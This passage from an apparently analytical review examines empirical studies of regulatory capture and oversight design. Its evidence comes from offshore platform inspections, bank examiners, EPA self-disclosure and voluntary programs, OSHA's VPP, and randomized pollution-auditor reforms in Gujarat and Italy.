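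Auditors who had done many audits found more, but those who already knew the particular factory found less. A buyer could therefore keep its most experienced auditors and send them to different factories. The main rival explanation for the second finding is again that the factory may have corrected what the team found on its first visit. To rule this out, a study would need to compare returning teams with new teams at factories that have had the same number of audits.

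### Oil platforms after an office closed

The Minerals Management Service, the offshore regulator whose inspectors took gifts at Lake Charles, had to inspect each production platform in the Gulf of Mexico at least once a year. Inspectors usually chose which platforms to visit from a list of those due. A lenient inspector could therefore pick his friends' platforms, and a conscientious one could keep returning to the most dangerous platforms. Either habit would distort a comparison between familiar and unfamiliar inspectors.

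Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013), in *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence*, used an office closure to study the effect of inspectors' familiarity with platforms. On October 1, 2003, the inspection office in Corpus Christi, Texas, closed, and the office in Lake Jackson took over its platforms. Before the closure, inspectors arriving at a platform in these two areas had been there an average of 1.4 times in the previous five years. Afterwards the average was 0.5, while in the rest of the Gulf it barely changed.

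Inspectors can issue a warning, order the operator to stop using a faulty piece of equipment (a component shut-in), or halt all production on the platform (a facility shut-in). Using 21,689 inspections from 2000 to 2006, the economists compared how enforcement changed in the merged district and elsewhere. Component shut-ins rose by 0.23 per inspection relative to the other districts, a large effect given an overall average of 0.37. Warnings and facility shut-ins did not change significantly. The number of inspectors per visit did not change, so larger teams do not explain the result.

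The raw averages make the finding look less secure:

| Component shut-ins per inspection | Before closure | After closure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged district | 0.38 | 0.46 | +0.08 |
| Other districts | 0.42 | 0.29 | −0.13 |

More than half of the gap comes from a fall in shut-ins in the other districts, so the result depends on the assumption that shut-ins in the merged district would also have fallen if the Corpus Christi office had stayed open. Muehlenbachs and colleagues support this assumption by showing that the two groups followed similar trends before 2003. But when they estimated the effect separately for each year, the increase in component shut-ins was statistically significant only in 2009 and 2010. Repeat visits had dropped soon after the closure, so if a loss of familiarity caused the increase, it should have appeared much earlier.

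The closure also changed who did the inspecting. The economists adjusted for how many inspections each inspector had carried out but, unlike Jin and Lee, not for how strict each inspector was. If the Lake Jackson staff had always been stricter than the Corpus Christi staff, shut-ins would have risen even if familiarity made no difference.

Accident records could help show whether the extra shut-ins were useful, but the paper is inconsistent about them. According to its results section, incidents such as spills, fires and injuries fell significantly relative to other districts, by 0.015 per platform in the six months after an inspection, compared with an average of 0.028. But according to its introduction and conclusion, familiarity had no significant effect on incidents. Companies also report these incidents themselves, and stricter inspectors may frighten them into reporting more.

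If the drop in incidents is real, it fits leniency better than the other two explanations. But the study covers only mild familiarity, because the lead inspector made sure that nobody inspected the same platform in consecutive years. An FAA inspector who works full time with one airline has far more contact with it, and these data cannot show whether the effect keeps growing with that much contact.

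### A second inspector on the helicopter

The same economists later focused on the size of inspection teams rather than familiarity. A bigger team might limit capture because a company has more people to win over. But agencies also tend to send bigger teams to platforms where they expect problems, so Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen used the weather to separate the two effects in *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence* (2013, revised 2015).

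Inspectors reach platforms by helicopter. When bad weather closes part of a district, inspectors who had planned to go there join colleagues flying to the part still open. Teams are therefore larger on days when wind speeds differ widely across the district, for reasons unrelated to the platforms they visit. The economists studied 2,008 inspections from Lake Jackson between October 2003 and September 2010 and measured the spread of wind speeds across five weather buoys at 8 a.m. each day.

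For every 100 inspections, an increase of one meter per second in that spread added about 6.2 inspectors and 1.6 facility shut-ins. Dividing the added shut-ins by the added inspectors gives an estimated 0.25 more facility shut-ins per visit for each additional inspector, compared with an average of 0.034 per visit. Stopping production can cost a large platform more than $900,000 a day. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be between about 0.02 and 0.48.

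The method passed several checks. The spread of wind speeds on the day before an inspection, the day after, or exactly a year earlier did not predict team size. Before the Corpus Christi closure, when the district was too small for its weather to vary much, the spread on the day of the inspection did not predict team size either. Platforms visited on days with uneven weather were similar in age, depth and production to those visited on other days.

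The reason larger teams are stricter is less clear. Muehlenbachs and colleagues suggest that inspectors may find it easier to resist pressure from platform staff when other inspectors are present. Some staff reportedly pleaded that they would lose a bonus or a job over a violation. In the simple comparison, which does not use the weather, component and facility shut-ins rose with team size but warnings did not. If larger teams were stricter only because they noticed more violations, warnings should have risen too.

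Another explanation is how inspectors divide their work on a platform. When two inspectors arrive, one reads the paperwork while the other tests safety devices. More time spent on testing could uncover more broken equipment, which inspectors normally shut down. A larger team could then produce this pattern of sanctions even if nobody had ever pressured a lone inspector.

The economists also argue that the agency could increase enforcement by sending more inspectors to fewer platforms. Their enforcement score counts a component shut-in as two warnings and a facility shut-in as four. By the weather method, an extra inspector adds 2.2 points to a visit, compared with 1.6 points for the average inspection. But the margin of error on the 2.2 includes zero, and the simple comparison gives an increase of only 0.6. If that figure is right, the extra inspector would increase enforcement more at another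 platform. The effect on accidents was too uncertain to show whether larger teams are better.

### State and federal examiners at the same bank

Platform inspectors become close to a firm by visiting it, but a state bank examiner may be close to local banks before meeting their managers, because the state's economy depends on them. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. This schedule gives researchers a nearly ideal way to compare state and federal examiners, because a bank cannot choose which one comes next and both apply the same rules.

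In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used confidential bank ratings from 1996 to 2010. Examiners rate a bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble) on its capital, loan quality, management and three other components. A worse rating can raise a bank's insurance premiums and block its mergers.

Federal examiners were consistently tougher than state examiners. They made 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55 percent of upgrades. As a result, the average bank's rating got worse after federal visits and partly recovered after state ones. Switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of its typical variation over time. The gap was widest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most discretion.

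Agarwal and colleagues tested whether federal examiners had been too harsh by looking at what happened to the banks later. States with a wider gap between state and federal ratings had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the government aid they received in the financial crisis. A bank with a gap one standard deviation wider was 40 percent more likely to become a "problem bank."

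That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because regulators define a problem bank as one with a rating of 4 or 5. A harsh federal examiner could both widen the gap and later put the bank on the list, even if it was in no danger. The economists tried to account for this by adjusting for the bank's earlier ratings. The state failure rates don't have this flaw, but states with lenient examiners may differ in other ways, and a weak local economy can both cause failures and make examiners reluctant to act.

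Before the alternating schedule began, state and federal examiners both oversaw these banks in every period. Once they took turns, the banks' ratings improved relative to those of similar national banks and savings institutions. The banks also reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital. One would expect these changes if the tougher examiner had set the standard when both were present. They suggest that alternating a strict overseer with a lenient one is a poor substitute for having the strict one every time.

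Banks also adjusted to the schedule by reporting more bad loans and lower profits in the two quarters before federal examiners were due. A predictable rotation lets firms prepare for the stricter examiners.

Local unemployment explained more of the states' leniency than any other factor the economists tested. State agencies with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. The economists found no support for the revolving door as an explanation.

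Much of this leniency is probably not capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition. A state examiner who is lenient with a bank because the county is losing jobs may leave depositors worse protected, but the bank need not have done anything to influence him. Part of the gap may also come from a shortage of skilled examiners rather than a difference in goals, since an agency without enough of them will miss problems it would have wanted to find.

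### When the supervisor's local office closes

Closeness does not always weaken oversight. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, found that after a US bank regulator closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, took on more debt relative to their capital and lent more than similar banks at the same time and place. All of this raised their risk of failure. *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017), by Gopalan and colleagues, concludes that the benefits of local supervision outweigh any conflicts of interest that come with it.

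*The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, by Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, reports a similar result for all three federal bank regulators, using office closures from 2002 to 2013. It covers small community banks, whose examiners travel to them from an office. Banks in the same county can have different federal regulators, so when one regulator closed its local office, its banks lost their nearby supervisors while other banks in the same local economy kept theirs.

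The affected banks increased their lending by 6 to 10 percent, especially riskier types such as commercial real estate loans. Their overall risk, measured by how large a loss they could absorb before failing, rose by 19 to 32 percent of the average. They also set aside less money for bad loans and set it aside later. The increase in risk was larger where the new office was farther away.

Banks that had lost their local supervisory office before the 2008–2009 financial crisis had more bad loans during it and were more likely to fail. This suggests that the increase in lending was harmful, rather than a welcome correction to overly strict supervision. Bank failures are better evidence of harm than changes in ratings because they do not depend on an examiner's opinion.

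Regulators do not seem to have chosen offices where banks were already heading for trouble. Lim and colleagues found that the condition of a local office's banks did not predict its closure, and that regulators tended to close offices near a regional headquarters whose workload had shrunk. The banks' lending and risk also rose only after the closures.

The loss of experienced staff is a more plausible rival explanation. When a savings-bank regulator moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, most of its examiners quit, and the institutions it oversaw became riskier. An office closure can likewise leave a bank with supervisors who are both new and farther away. The larger effects at greater distances suggest that distance itself mattered, although supervisors may also have been more likely to quit when the new office was far away.

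Lim and colleagues acknowledge that capture and better information can operate at the same time, and their comparison measures only which was stronger on average. Local supervisors may well have done some favors for banks they knew. If so, the value of the information they gained by being nearby outweighed the harm from those favors.

The platform and bank studies both used office closures but seem to reach opposite conclusions, partly because they measured different things. Researchers mainly measured the sanctions inspectors issued on the platforms, and how much risk the firms took at the banks. A distant supervisor could issue more sanctions and still miss the risks that matter.

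The work of platform inspectors and bank examiners also differs. Platform inspectors follow a list of possible violations that specifies how to respond to each one, and an inspector who does not know the firm can test whether a valve trips at the right pressure. Bank examiners cannot use a list to judge whether a developer will repay a loan. That depends on the local property market and the honesty of the bank's managers, which an examiner based nearby can judge better. If this explanation is correct, rotating inspectors should harm inspections little where they test equipment against a fixed standard and much more where they have to judge a firm's decisions. The same distinction would apply to the rotation rules proposed for AI evaluators.

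### The prospect of a private job

Familiarity and distance describe a firm's present relationship with its regulator, but the revolving door means that officials may also be influenced by the hope of a future job. That hope may make an official lenient, as in Laffont and Tirole's model, or tough, if employers want people who have shown they can find violations and win cases.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found evidence of leniency by comparing the decisions of US Patent and Trademark Office examiners with their later careers. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms. Better applications from those firms would not easily explain why the examiners were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them, or why the leniency was strongest in years when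 firms were recruiting. The resulting patents seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them less often.

In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and three coauthors followed the careers of 336 SEC enforcement lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They found that enforcement was more aggressive when the lawyers later joined law firms that defended clients against the SEC. Lawyers based in Washington were an exception, with some signs that they had gone easy on defendants.

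The SEC result does not prove that the hope of a job made lawyers tougher, because talented lawyers probably win larger penalties and also receive more job offers. The patent study has better evidence on motive, since talent alone would not explain why examiners became more generous when firms were hiring.

Both findings can be right, because the employers benefit from different behavior. A firm that applies for patents gains directly from a generous examiner. A defense firm represents clients against the SEC, and hiring a lawyer who has beaten such firms in court helps it attract clients. The revolving door explained nothing in the case of the state bank examiners, which suggests that in some agencies it may not matter much either way.

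An airline that hires a safety inspector to manage its self-disclosures, as Southwest did, may want someone who knows the rules thoroughly or someone whose former colleagues trust him. A cooling-off period would reduce inspectors' temptation to be lenient, but also their incentive to become good enough at the work that a firm would want to hire them. A cooling-off period is most useful where one firm employs most of the people who leave an agency, since an inspector there has few other employers to impress.

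## Compliance records of self-disclosure and partnership programs

To judge a cooperative program, researchers have to compare firms that join with firms that don't, but the two groups usually differed before the program began. Suppose 500 well-run plants have one accident each a year and 500 badly run plants have three. If 80 percent of the well-run plants and 20 percent of the badly run ones join a program, members will average 1.4 accidents a year and non-members 2.6, even if the program does nothing.

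Some regulators widen the compliance gap between participants and other firms by admitting only firms with good records. A fairer comparison tracks the same plants before and after they join, alongside plants that were similar at the start. US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records allow this comparison for the agency's Audit Policy, a self-disclosure program, because they cover disclosures, inspections and pollution for the same plants.

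### What companies disclose

Under the Audit Policy, which the EPA introduced in 1995, a company owes no punitive penalty for a violation if it finds the violation through its own audits, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 days and meets several other conditions (Stafford 2007, *Should You Turn Yourself In?*). The company must still pay whatever it saved by breaking the rule, so it cannot profit by violating on purpose and then confessing. The FAA, by contrast, collects nothing from an airline whose disclosure it accepts.

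Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared 137 disclosure cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with some 18,400 cases that the EPA brought in the usual way. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations but only 17 percent of those the EPA found itself. The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed 511 violations for not telling authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites.

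Neither a few huge cases like GTE's nor missing data can explain the difference. The three largest cases involving several laws accounted for 1,493 violations, but even if all of those were paperwork violations, paperwork would still make up about 85 percent of the rest. If every EPA-found violation of unrecorded type had been a paperwork violation, the paperwork share of EPA-found violations would rise only to about a third.

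Paperwork violations can be serious, since a fire crew needs to know which chemicals a building contains. But the EPA also proposed lower fines, before any discount, for disclosed violations. That comparison is less certain, because about half of the EPA's ordinary records listed no fine.

Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that some companies may disclose minor violations to discourage inspections or to distract the EPA from worse problems. But the policy's terms would produce much of this pattern of minor disclosures even without deception. The EPA excludes violations that caused serious harm, as well as those found through legally required monitoring, which is how a plant would discover many illegal emissions. Checking emissions voluntarily is also expensive. To comply at its Texas facilities, Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks.

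The rule about savings also affects which violations companies disclose. Suppose a missing form and a missing pollution filter each carry a punitive fine of $50,000, but the company saved $1,000 by omitting the form and $400,000 by omitting the filter. If it discloses, it pays only the savings, which are $1,000 for the form and $400,000 for the filter. If it stays silent and the EPA catches one violation in ten, it pays an average of $5,100 for the form and $45,000 for the filter. A company that cares only about money will therefore disclose the missing form but not the missing filter, whether or not it means to distract anyone.

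### After the disclosure

A company can use self-disclosure as a decoy only if the regulator responds by looking elsewhere. The EPA never promised to do so, and in 1986 it told a commenter that agreeing to forgo inspections was "fraught with legal and policy obstacles." Its staff also disagreed about what a disclosure meant. One inspector told Toffel and Short, who studied the policy's results, that she would be less suspicious of a company that disclosed, while another said he would be more suspicious because a plant that makes one mistake is probably making others.

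Stafford found that US hazardous waste facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected afterwards, and that the reduction was larger for facilities with poor records. Her explanation builds on a model in which the regulator divides facilities into a trusted group that it inspects rarely and a target group that it inspects often. If inspectors find a violation, the facility goes into the target group. Disclosing a violation can help it get out, so a facility that the regulator already trusts has less to gain from disclosure.

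In the working paper *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) examined plants covered by the Clean Air Act. They matched 688 disclosers with about 19,300 plants that had not disclosed. Each discloser's matches were in the same industry and had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the disclosure. The comparison ran from two years before the disclosure to five years after. For plants that had to report toxic releases, Toffel and Short also counted one-time releases, such as those from a ruptured tank.

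| Change after disclosure, relative to matched plants | All disclosers | Clean recent record | Recent violations or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | −17% | −23% | No detectable change |
| One-time toxic releases | −20% | −23% | −7%, not statistically significant |

The 20 percent fall amounts to 0.35 fewer releases a year at plants that had averaged 1.7. If most disclosures were meant to distract inspectors from worse violations, releases should not have fallen at the plants that inspectors had begun to visit less often. The fall is therefore evidence that most plants with clean records were not hiding something worse.

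Toffel and Short did not match plants on their past releases, so some plants may have disclosed after an unusually bad year and then returned to normal. They found no significant difference in trends before the disclosure, which makes this explanation less likely. Companies also report their own releases, and a plant that sees fewer inspectors may report less carefully. Still, releases are a better measure than violations, because fewer inspections would reduce the violations found even if the plant had not changed.

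The policy may not have caused the improvement. A new and better environmental manager, for example, might both start disclosing a plant's violations and reduce its spills. The cause matters little to an agency deciding where to send its inspectors, since disclosure can help it identify well-run plants either way. Toffel and Short treat disclosure mainly as such a signal. An agency that hopes disclosure will reform its worst plants has much more reason to care about the cause, and the results for those plants are discouraging. But the difference in releases between plants with clean and poor records fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the policy may have helped some poor performers too.

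The published version, Toffel and Short (2011), reports that disclosers improved their regulatory compliance and environmental performance. It concludes that the reduced enforcement they received appears to have been warranted.

Stafford's results conflict with the working paper's on whether facilities with poor records benefit from disclosing. In her hazardous waste data, these facilities gained the most, whereas in the working paper's air pollution data they gained nothing detectable. The two studies cover different laws, and hers looked at only two years of enforcement, so inspectors may really have behaved differently. If her result is more typical, a company with a bad record could reduce its inspections by disclosing a trivial violation. Stafford raises this possibility, but fewer inspections alone do not show that any company planned it.

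In the 1990s, the EPA's 33/50 program publicly recognized companies that pledged to cut their toxic releases. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found evidence that regulators relaxed their scrutiny of participants and that companies joined partly because they expected this. The public benefits from this arrangement if participants pollute less, but it starts to resemble capture if they give nothing in return for the lighter scrutiny.

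### Disclosure where inspection is weak

Stafford also found that facilities the EPA inspected often were more likely to disclose violations than those it seldom inspected. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found the same tendency among plants that had recently faced an inspection or enforcement action, or that an EPA initiative had targeted. Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts this, because disclosure is attractive only when a violator who stays silent risks punishment.

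Inspections may not increase disclosure as much as they appear to. Inspectors tend to visit plants they suspect of violations, and those plants may have more to disclose. Some EPA initiatives also invited the targeted plants to review their compliance and report what they found, so a rise in disclosures is to be expected. Some research on the Audit Policy has not found that inspections increase its use.

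Inspections may also affect whether companies keep their promises to police themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel found that companies were more likely to keep such a promise when regulators watched them closely and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Companies with poor compliance histories were less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

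An agency short of inspectors has the strongest reason to hope that self-disclosure can replace inspections. In 1999 the EPA noted that about half the states lacked the resources to carry out the inspections they had committed to. The findings above suggest that if such a state cut inspections and waited for companies to come forward, it would receive fewer disclosures and companies would keep fewer of their promises. That prediction goes somewhat beyond the evidence, which comes from comparing plants with more and fewer inspections under a regulator that still had inspectors.

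Rewarding disclosure with fewer inspections can create the same problem on a smaller scale, because it weakens a company's reason to disclose the next violation. An exemption from routine inspections weakens that reason much more than a 17 percent cut in inspections, which leaves most of it in place.

Several states went further than the EPA and gave companies immunity for violations they reported. Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship (2013) summarizes a study of manufacturers in which reduced penalties for self-reporting lowered both pollution and inspections, while immunity generally raised both. This fits the theory that penalties deter violations less when companies can avoid them by self-reporting. But legislatures that grant immunity may also favor industry in other ways that could themselves raise pollution.

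### Keeping an exemplary status after a death

While the Audit Policy forgives particular violations, other programs give a whole site a special status, which the regulator must then be willing to revoke. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, started its Voluntary Protection Programs in 1982 to recognize worksites with exemplary safety. Members must maintain a comprehensive safety program and low injury rates, and in return OSHA exempts them from routine inspections. The programs covered more than 2,200 worksites by 2009, according to EHS Today's *OSHA to Evaluate VPP* (2009).

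GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) examined the 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA's membership files for those sites contained no record that the program's regional staff had responded to the deaths, such as by reviewing a site's safety system or deciding whether it should stay in the program. Inspection files and interviews with regional officials showed that some of the sites had violations related to the deaths, including one with seven serious violations. As a result, GAO found, some sites kept their status although they no longer met the definition of an exemplary workplace.

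A program with so many worksites will probably see some deaths in more than five years, even if the employers are unusually careful, so deaths at thirty sites do not prove that membership made workplaces dangerous. OSHA's response to the deaths is more revealing. The inspection files recorded the violations, so OSHA had the evidence it needed to reconsider a site's membership, much as the FAA had the evidence it needed to ground Southwest's aircraft.

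GAO attributed the weak oversight partly to missing internal controls, such as reviews by OSHA's national office. This is evidence of poor administration, but it does not show that employers sought weak oversight. Capture is still a risk in such a program, because an agency that has publicly called a site exemplary will be embarrassed to withdraw the title after a death, and the employer will want to keep it.

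It is also hard to tell whether members were safer than other employers. GAO had already reported in 2004 that OSHA lacked the data to fully assess its voluntary programs. Members needed low injury rates to join, so they should look safer from the start. They also had a reason to leave injuries off their records, because their status depended on a low rate. The membership changed too. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Voluntary Workplace Safety Program Needs Oversight, Says Study* (2009) reports that sites with fewer than 100 workers grew from 28 percent of the total in 2003 to 39 percent in 2008. A change in the average injury rate over those years could therefore reflect who was joining rather than the program's effect.

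The U.S. Department of Labor, OSHA's parent department, announced in June 2009 that OSHA would address the problems and evaluate the program. In August, OSHA's acting head, Jordan Barab, sent regional administrators a memorandum, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), listing changes they had to make.

### The EPA's flagship program

The EPA made larger claims for its National Environmental Performance Track, which it founded during the Clinton administration and disbanded early in the Obama administration. Members committed to exceed legal requirements in exchange for publicity and modest regulatory relief. EPA officials said the program attracted hundreds of the country's "top" environmental performers and led them to make significant further gains.

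Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, found no proof that Performance Track's members were top performers. Members stood out most for how much they reached out to government and community groups. In *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?* (The Regulatory Review, 2014), they say the program "never achieved any demonstrable success." Regulators could easily miss this form of selection. Companies that enjoy working with government are likely to join a program that involves it, and the officials who run the program may take their friendliness as a sign of good performance.

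The blog post *government sponsored greenwashing* (2008) quotes a newspaper investigation that obtained an internal EPA analysis, which found "considerable non-compliance" among members. At the time, six member companies had serious violations and 43 had other formal enforcement actions pending. We cannot conclude from these numbers that members were worse than average without figures for similar companies outside the program, but the numbers are hard to reconcile with the EPA's praise.

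The same post reports that the EPA's inspector general sampled 30 members and found only two that had met all four of their environmental goals. This result is compatible with members meeting half of their goals, because a company with an even chance of meeting each goal would meet all four only one time in 16, or about twice in a sample of 30. Members that missed a goal did not necessarily break the law, since the goals went beyond legal requirements.

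Members received their rewards regardless of what they achieved. In 2007 two congressmen listed the marketing help the EPA gave members, which included posters, flags, vehicle signs and draft letters of congratulation for state governors to sign. Toffel and Short argue that a regulator can learn from a signal only if a badly run company would find it too burdensome to imitate. A company that discloses a violation has to audit itself and admit that it broke the law, while joining most voluntary environmental programs is far less burdensome. Toffel and Short cite a 2008 meta-analysis by Darnall and Sides, which found that participants in such programs did not improve more than non-participants.

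Performance Track screened applicants' records, but Coglianese and Nash doubt that a program like it could have produced dramatic gains. Few companies would rebuild a plant in exchange for flags and modest regulatory relief. The EPA could have attracted more members with a bigger reward, such as an exemption from inspections, but this would have appealed most to the companies with the most to hide from inspectors.

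## Experiments on who chooses, pays and directs inspectors

Companies chose whether to join Performance Track or disclose a violation, but in an experiment, firms are assigned to different kinds of oversight at random. Economists have run two large experiments on pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Public agencies in Italy and California created something close to an experiment when they picked auditors or workplaces at random.

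### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996, a court order has required many of Gujarat's most polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator, which can fine or close a plant that exceeds the limits.

The scheme already had several common safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for filing false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant still chose and paid the auditor. Rotation may help if inspectors grow inattentive, which is one explanation for the repeat-visit results in restaurants and factories, but it does little if a plant can replace one lenient auditor with another.

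Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement at 473 plants, mostly textile factories. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

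- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

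Near the end of the second year, the researchers also rechecked some plants that were still under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported roughly 85 percent of readings as within the legal limit, but only 56 percent were within it when rechecked. About 29 percent of readings were therefore false passes. The researchers were more likely to recheck plants whose auditors also worked under the new rules, so the figure for all plants under the old rules may be somewhat different.

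The false readings clustered just below the legal limit. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors placed 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. The rechecks found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit. If the clustering had come from plants spending only as much on pollution control as the law demands, or from a captured regulator setting the limit where plants already were, the rechecks would have clustered just below the limit too, but most were above it.

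The new rules cut false passes by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Auditors still misreported some results, and reported 39 percent of plants as just under the particulate limit when rechecks found 14 percent there.

Some audit firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules. Most of the dishonesty therefore came from the old rules, and if an agency had kept those rules and replaced only its worst auditors, the replacements would probably have behaved in much the same way.

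### Cleaner plants, but only the dirtiest ones

A survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on extremely high readings at a few plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1 percent of readings shrinks it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

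The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, but plants far above the limit can cut pollution substantially and still exceed it. For example, organic waste in water averaged 191 milligrams per liter in the rechecks at plants that discharged without further treatment, against a limit of 30. If organic waste fell as much as water pollution did on average, a typical plant would have cut about 60 milligrams per liter and still been at more than four times the limit.

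The dirtiest plants probably responded most to truthful audits because the board was most likely to punish them. When its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 percent of cases. It did so in more than 70 percent of cases when the reading was above ten times the limit.

The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They warn that these estimates depend on strong assumptions and that the results could fade if auditors began to collude with the people who recheck their work.

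### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant under the new rules was subject to all of them, so the experiment cannot measure what each rule contributed. The sample was too small to test the rules separately. There is some weaker evidence about two of them.

| Part | Problem it addresses | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Plants shop for a lenient auditor | None from Gujarat |
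| Fixed fee from a central pool | Plants pay for good results, and auditors save money by skipping measurements | None from Gujarat |
| Rechecks | Nobody notices false readings | Auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules after a surprise recheck |
| Accuracy bonus | Honesty earns the auditor nothing | Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began |

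The evidence that the bonus had an effect is fairly persuasive because reported pollution had been falling at these plants and rose abruptly at the start of the second year. But something else could have changed at the same time.

Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts of the reform would have worked alone. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still make up readings if nobody rechecked them. With rechecks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract business. With random assignment but a fee below the cost of measurement, the plant would get an honest, independent auditor who could not afford to take the readings.

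The bonus was also small. The gap between the highest and lowest pay was 17,500 rupees ($350), and a plant that feared closure could easily have offered more. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a reward that small would not keep an inspector honest if a bribe were easy to arrange. So either bribes were hard to arrange with an auditor the plant had not chosen, or most plants had too little at stake to try. The board's leniency toward moderate violations makes the second explanation plausible, so the same package might be less effective where an honest report would cost a firm millions.

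### Italian auditors drawn by lot

Italy's reform of municipal auditing comes closer to isolating the effect of random assignment. Outside accountants must check every Italian municipality's budget, and they also advise the municipality throughout the year. Until 2012, the mayor effectively chose them through a majority on the council. During the European debt crisis, the national government introduced a lottery to select auditors, which applied to each municipality when its current auditor's three-year term ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) uses these arbitrary differences in timing to compare municipalities that got a randomly drawn auditor early with those still waiting, using data on 5,603 municipalities from 2007 to 2015.

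National rules kept auditors' fees within narrow limits before and after the reform, and auditors already reported to a national court of auditors. The reform therefore mainly changed who chose them. The lottery draws three names for each post and the municipality must take them in the order drawn, so a mayor cannot pick a favorite.

| Share of auditors who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lived in the municipality they audited | 31% | Under 1% |
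| Served a second term there | 57% | 1% |
| Shared a surname with a local politician | 7% | 1% |

Municipalities with a randomly drawn auditor increased their debt repayments by 9 percent and their budget surplus by 8 percent, mostly by collecting over 20 percent more property tax. Tax rates did not explain the increase in revenue, which was larger where more buildings had been missing from the tax rolls. Mayors had apparently tolerated tax evasion by voters when they could pick their own auditors.

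Three comparisons suggest that capture was part of the original problem. The reform had more effect where the previous auditor had lived locally, where that auditor was still in a first term and could hope for reappointment, and where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. The last result seems to conflict with the bank studies, in which losing a nearby supervisor made banks riskier. But a municipal budget is probably easier to judge from documents than a developer's ability to repay a loan.

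The lottery also changed who did the work. Almost 14,000 accountants joined the list, and in small municipalities the improvement came largely from these newcomers. But the effect was still sizable in municipalities with 5,000 or more inhabitants, where the law requires previous municipal experience, so newcomers cannot explain all of the improvement.

The study measures whether municipalities met the national government's goals. Unlike the Gujarat study, it does not recheck the auditors' reports. It may understate the effect, because municipalities still waiting for the lottery improved when their neighbors got a new auditor. Vannutelli later reported that the gains were larger with more expert auditors, which suggests that an agency that selects only for independence may lose useful knowledge.

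Large municipalities partly reversed the reform in December 2019, when they negotiated with the national government and regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

### When inspectors choose where to go

Gujarat's plants had misused their choice of auditor. The second experiment limited how freely the board's inspectors could choose which plants to visit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the inspection rate at half of 960 plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random.

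Plants with twice as many inspections complied only slightly more often, which suggests that the problem was not simply too few inspections. Before the study, the plants averaged about 1.2 inspections a year, and roughly 40 percent had fewer than the rules prescribed. The board's officials also had no reason to treat the extra inspections less seriously, because those who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from which group, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) in *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*.

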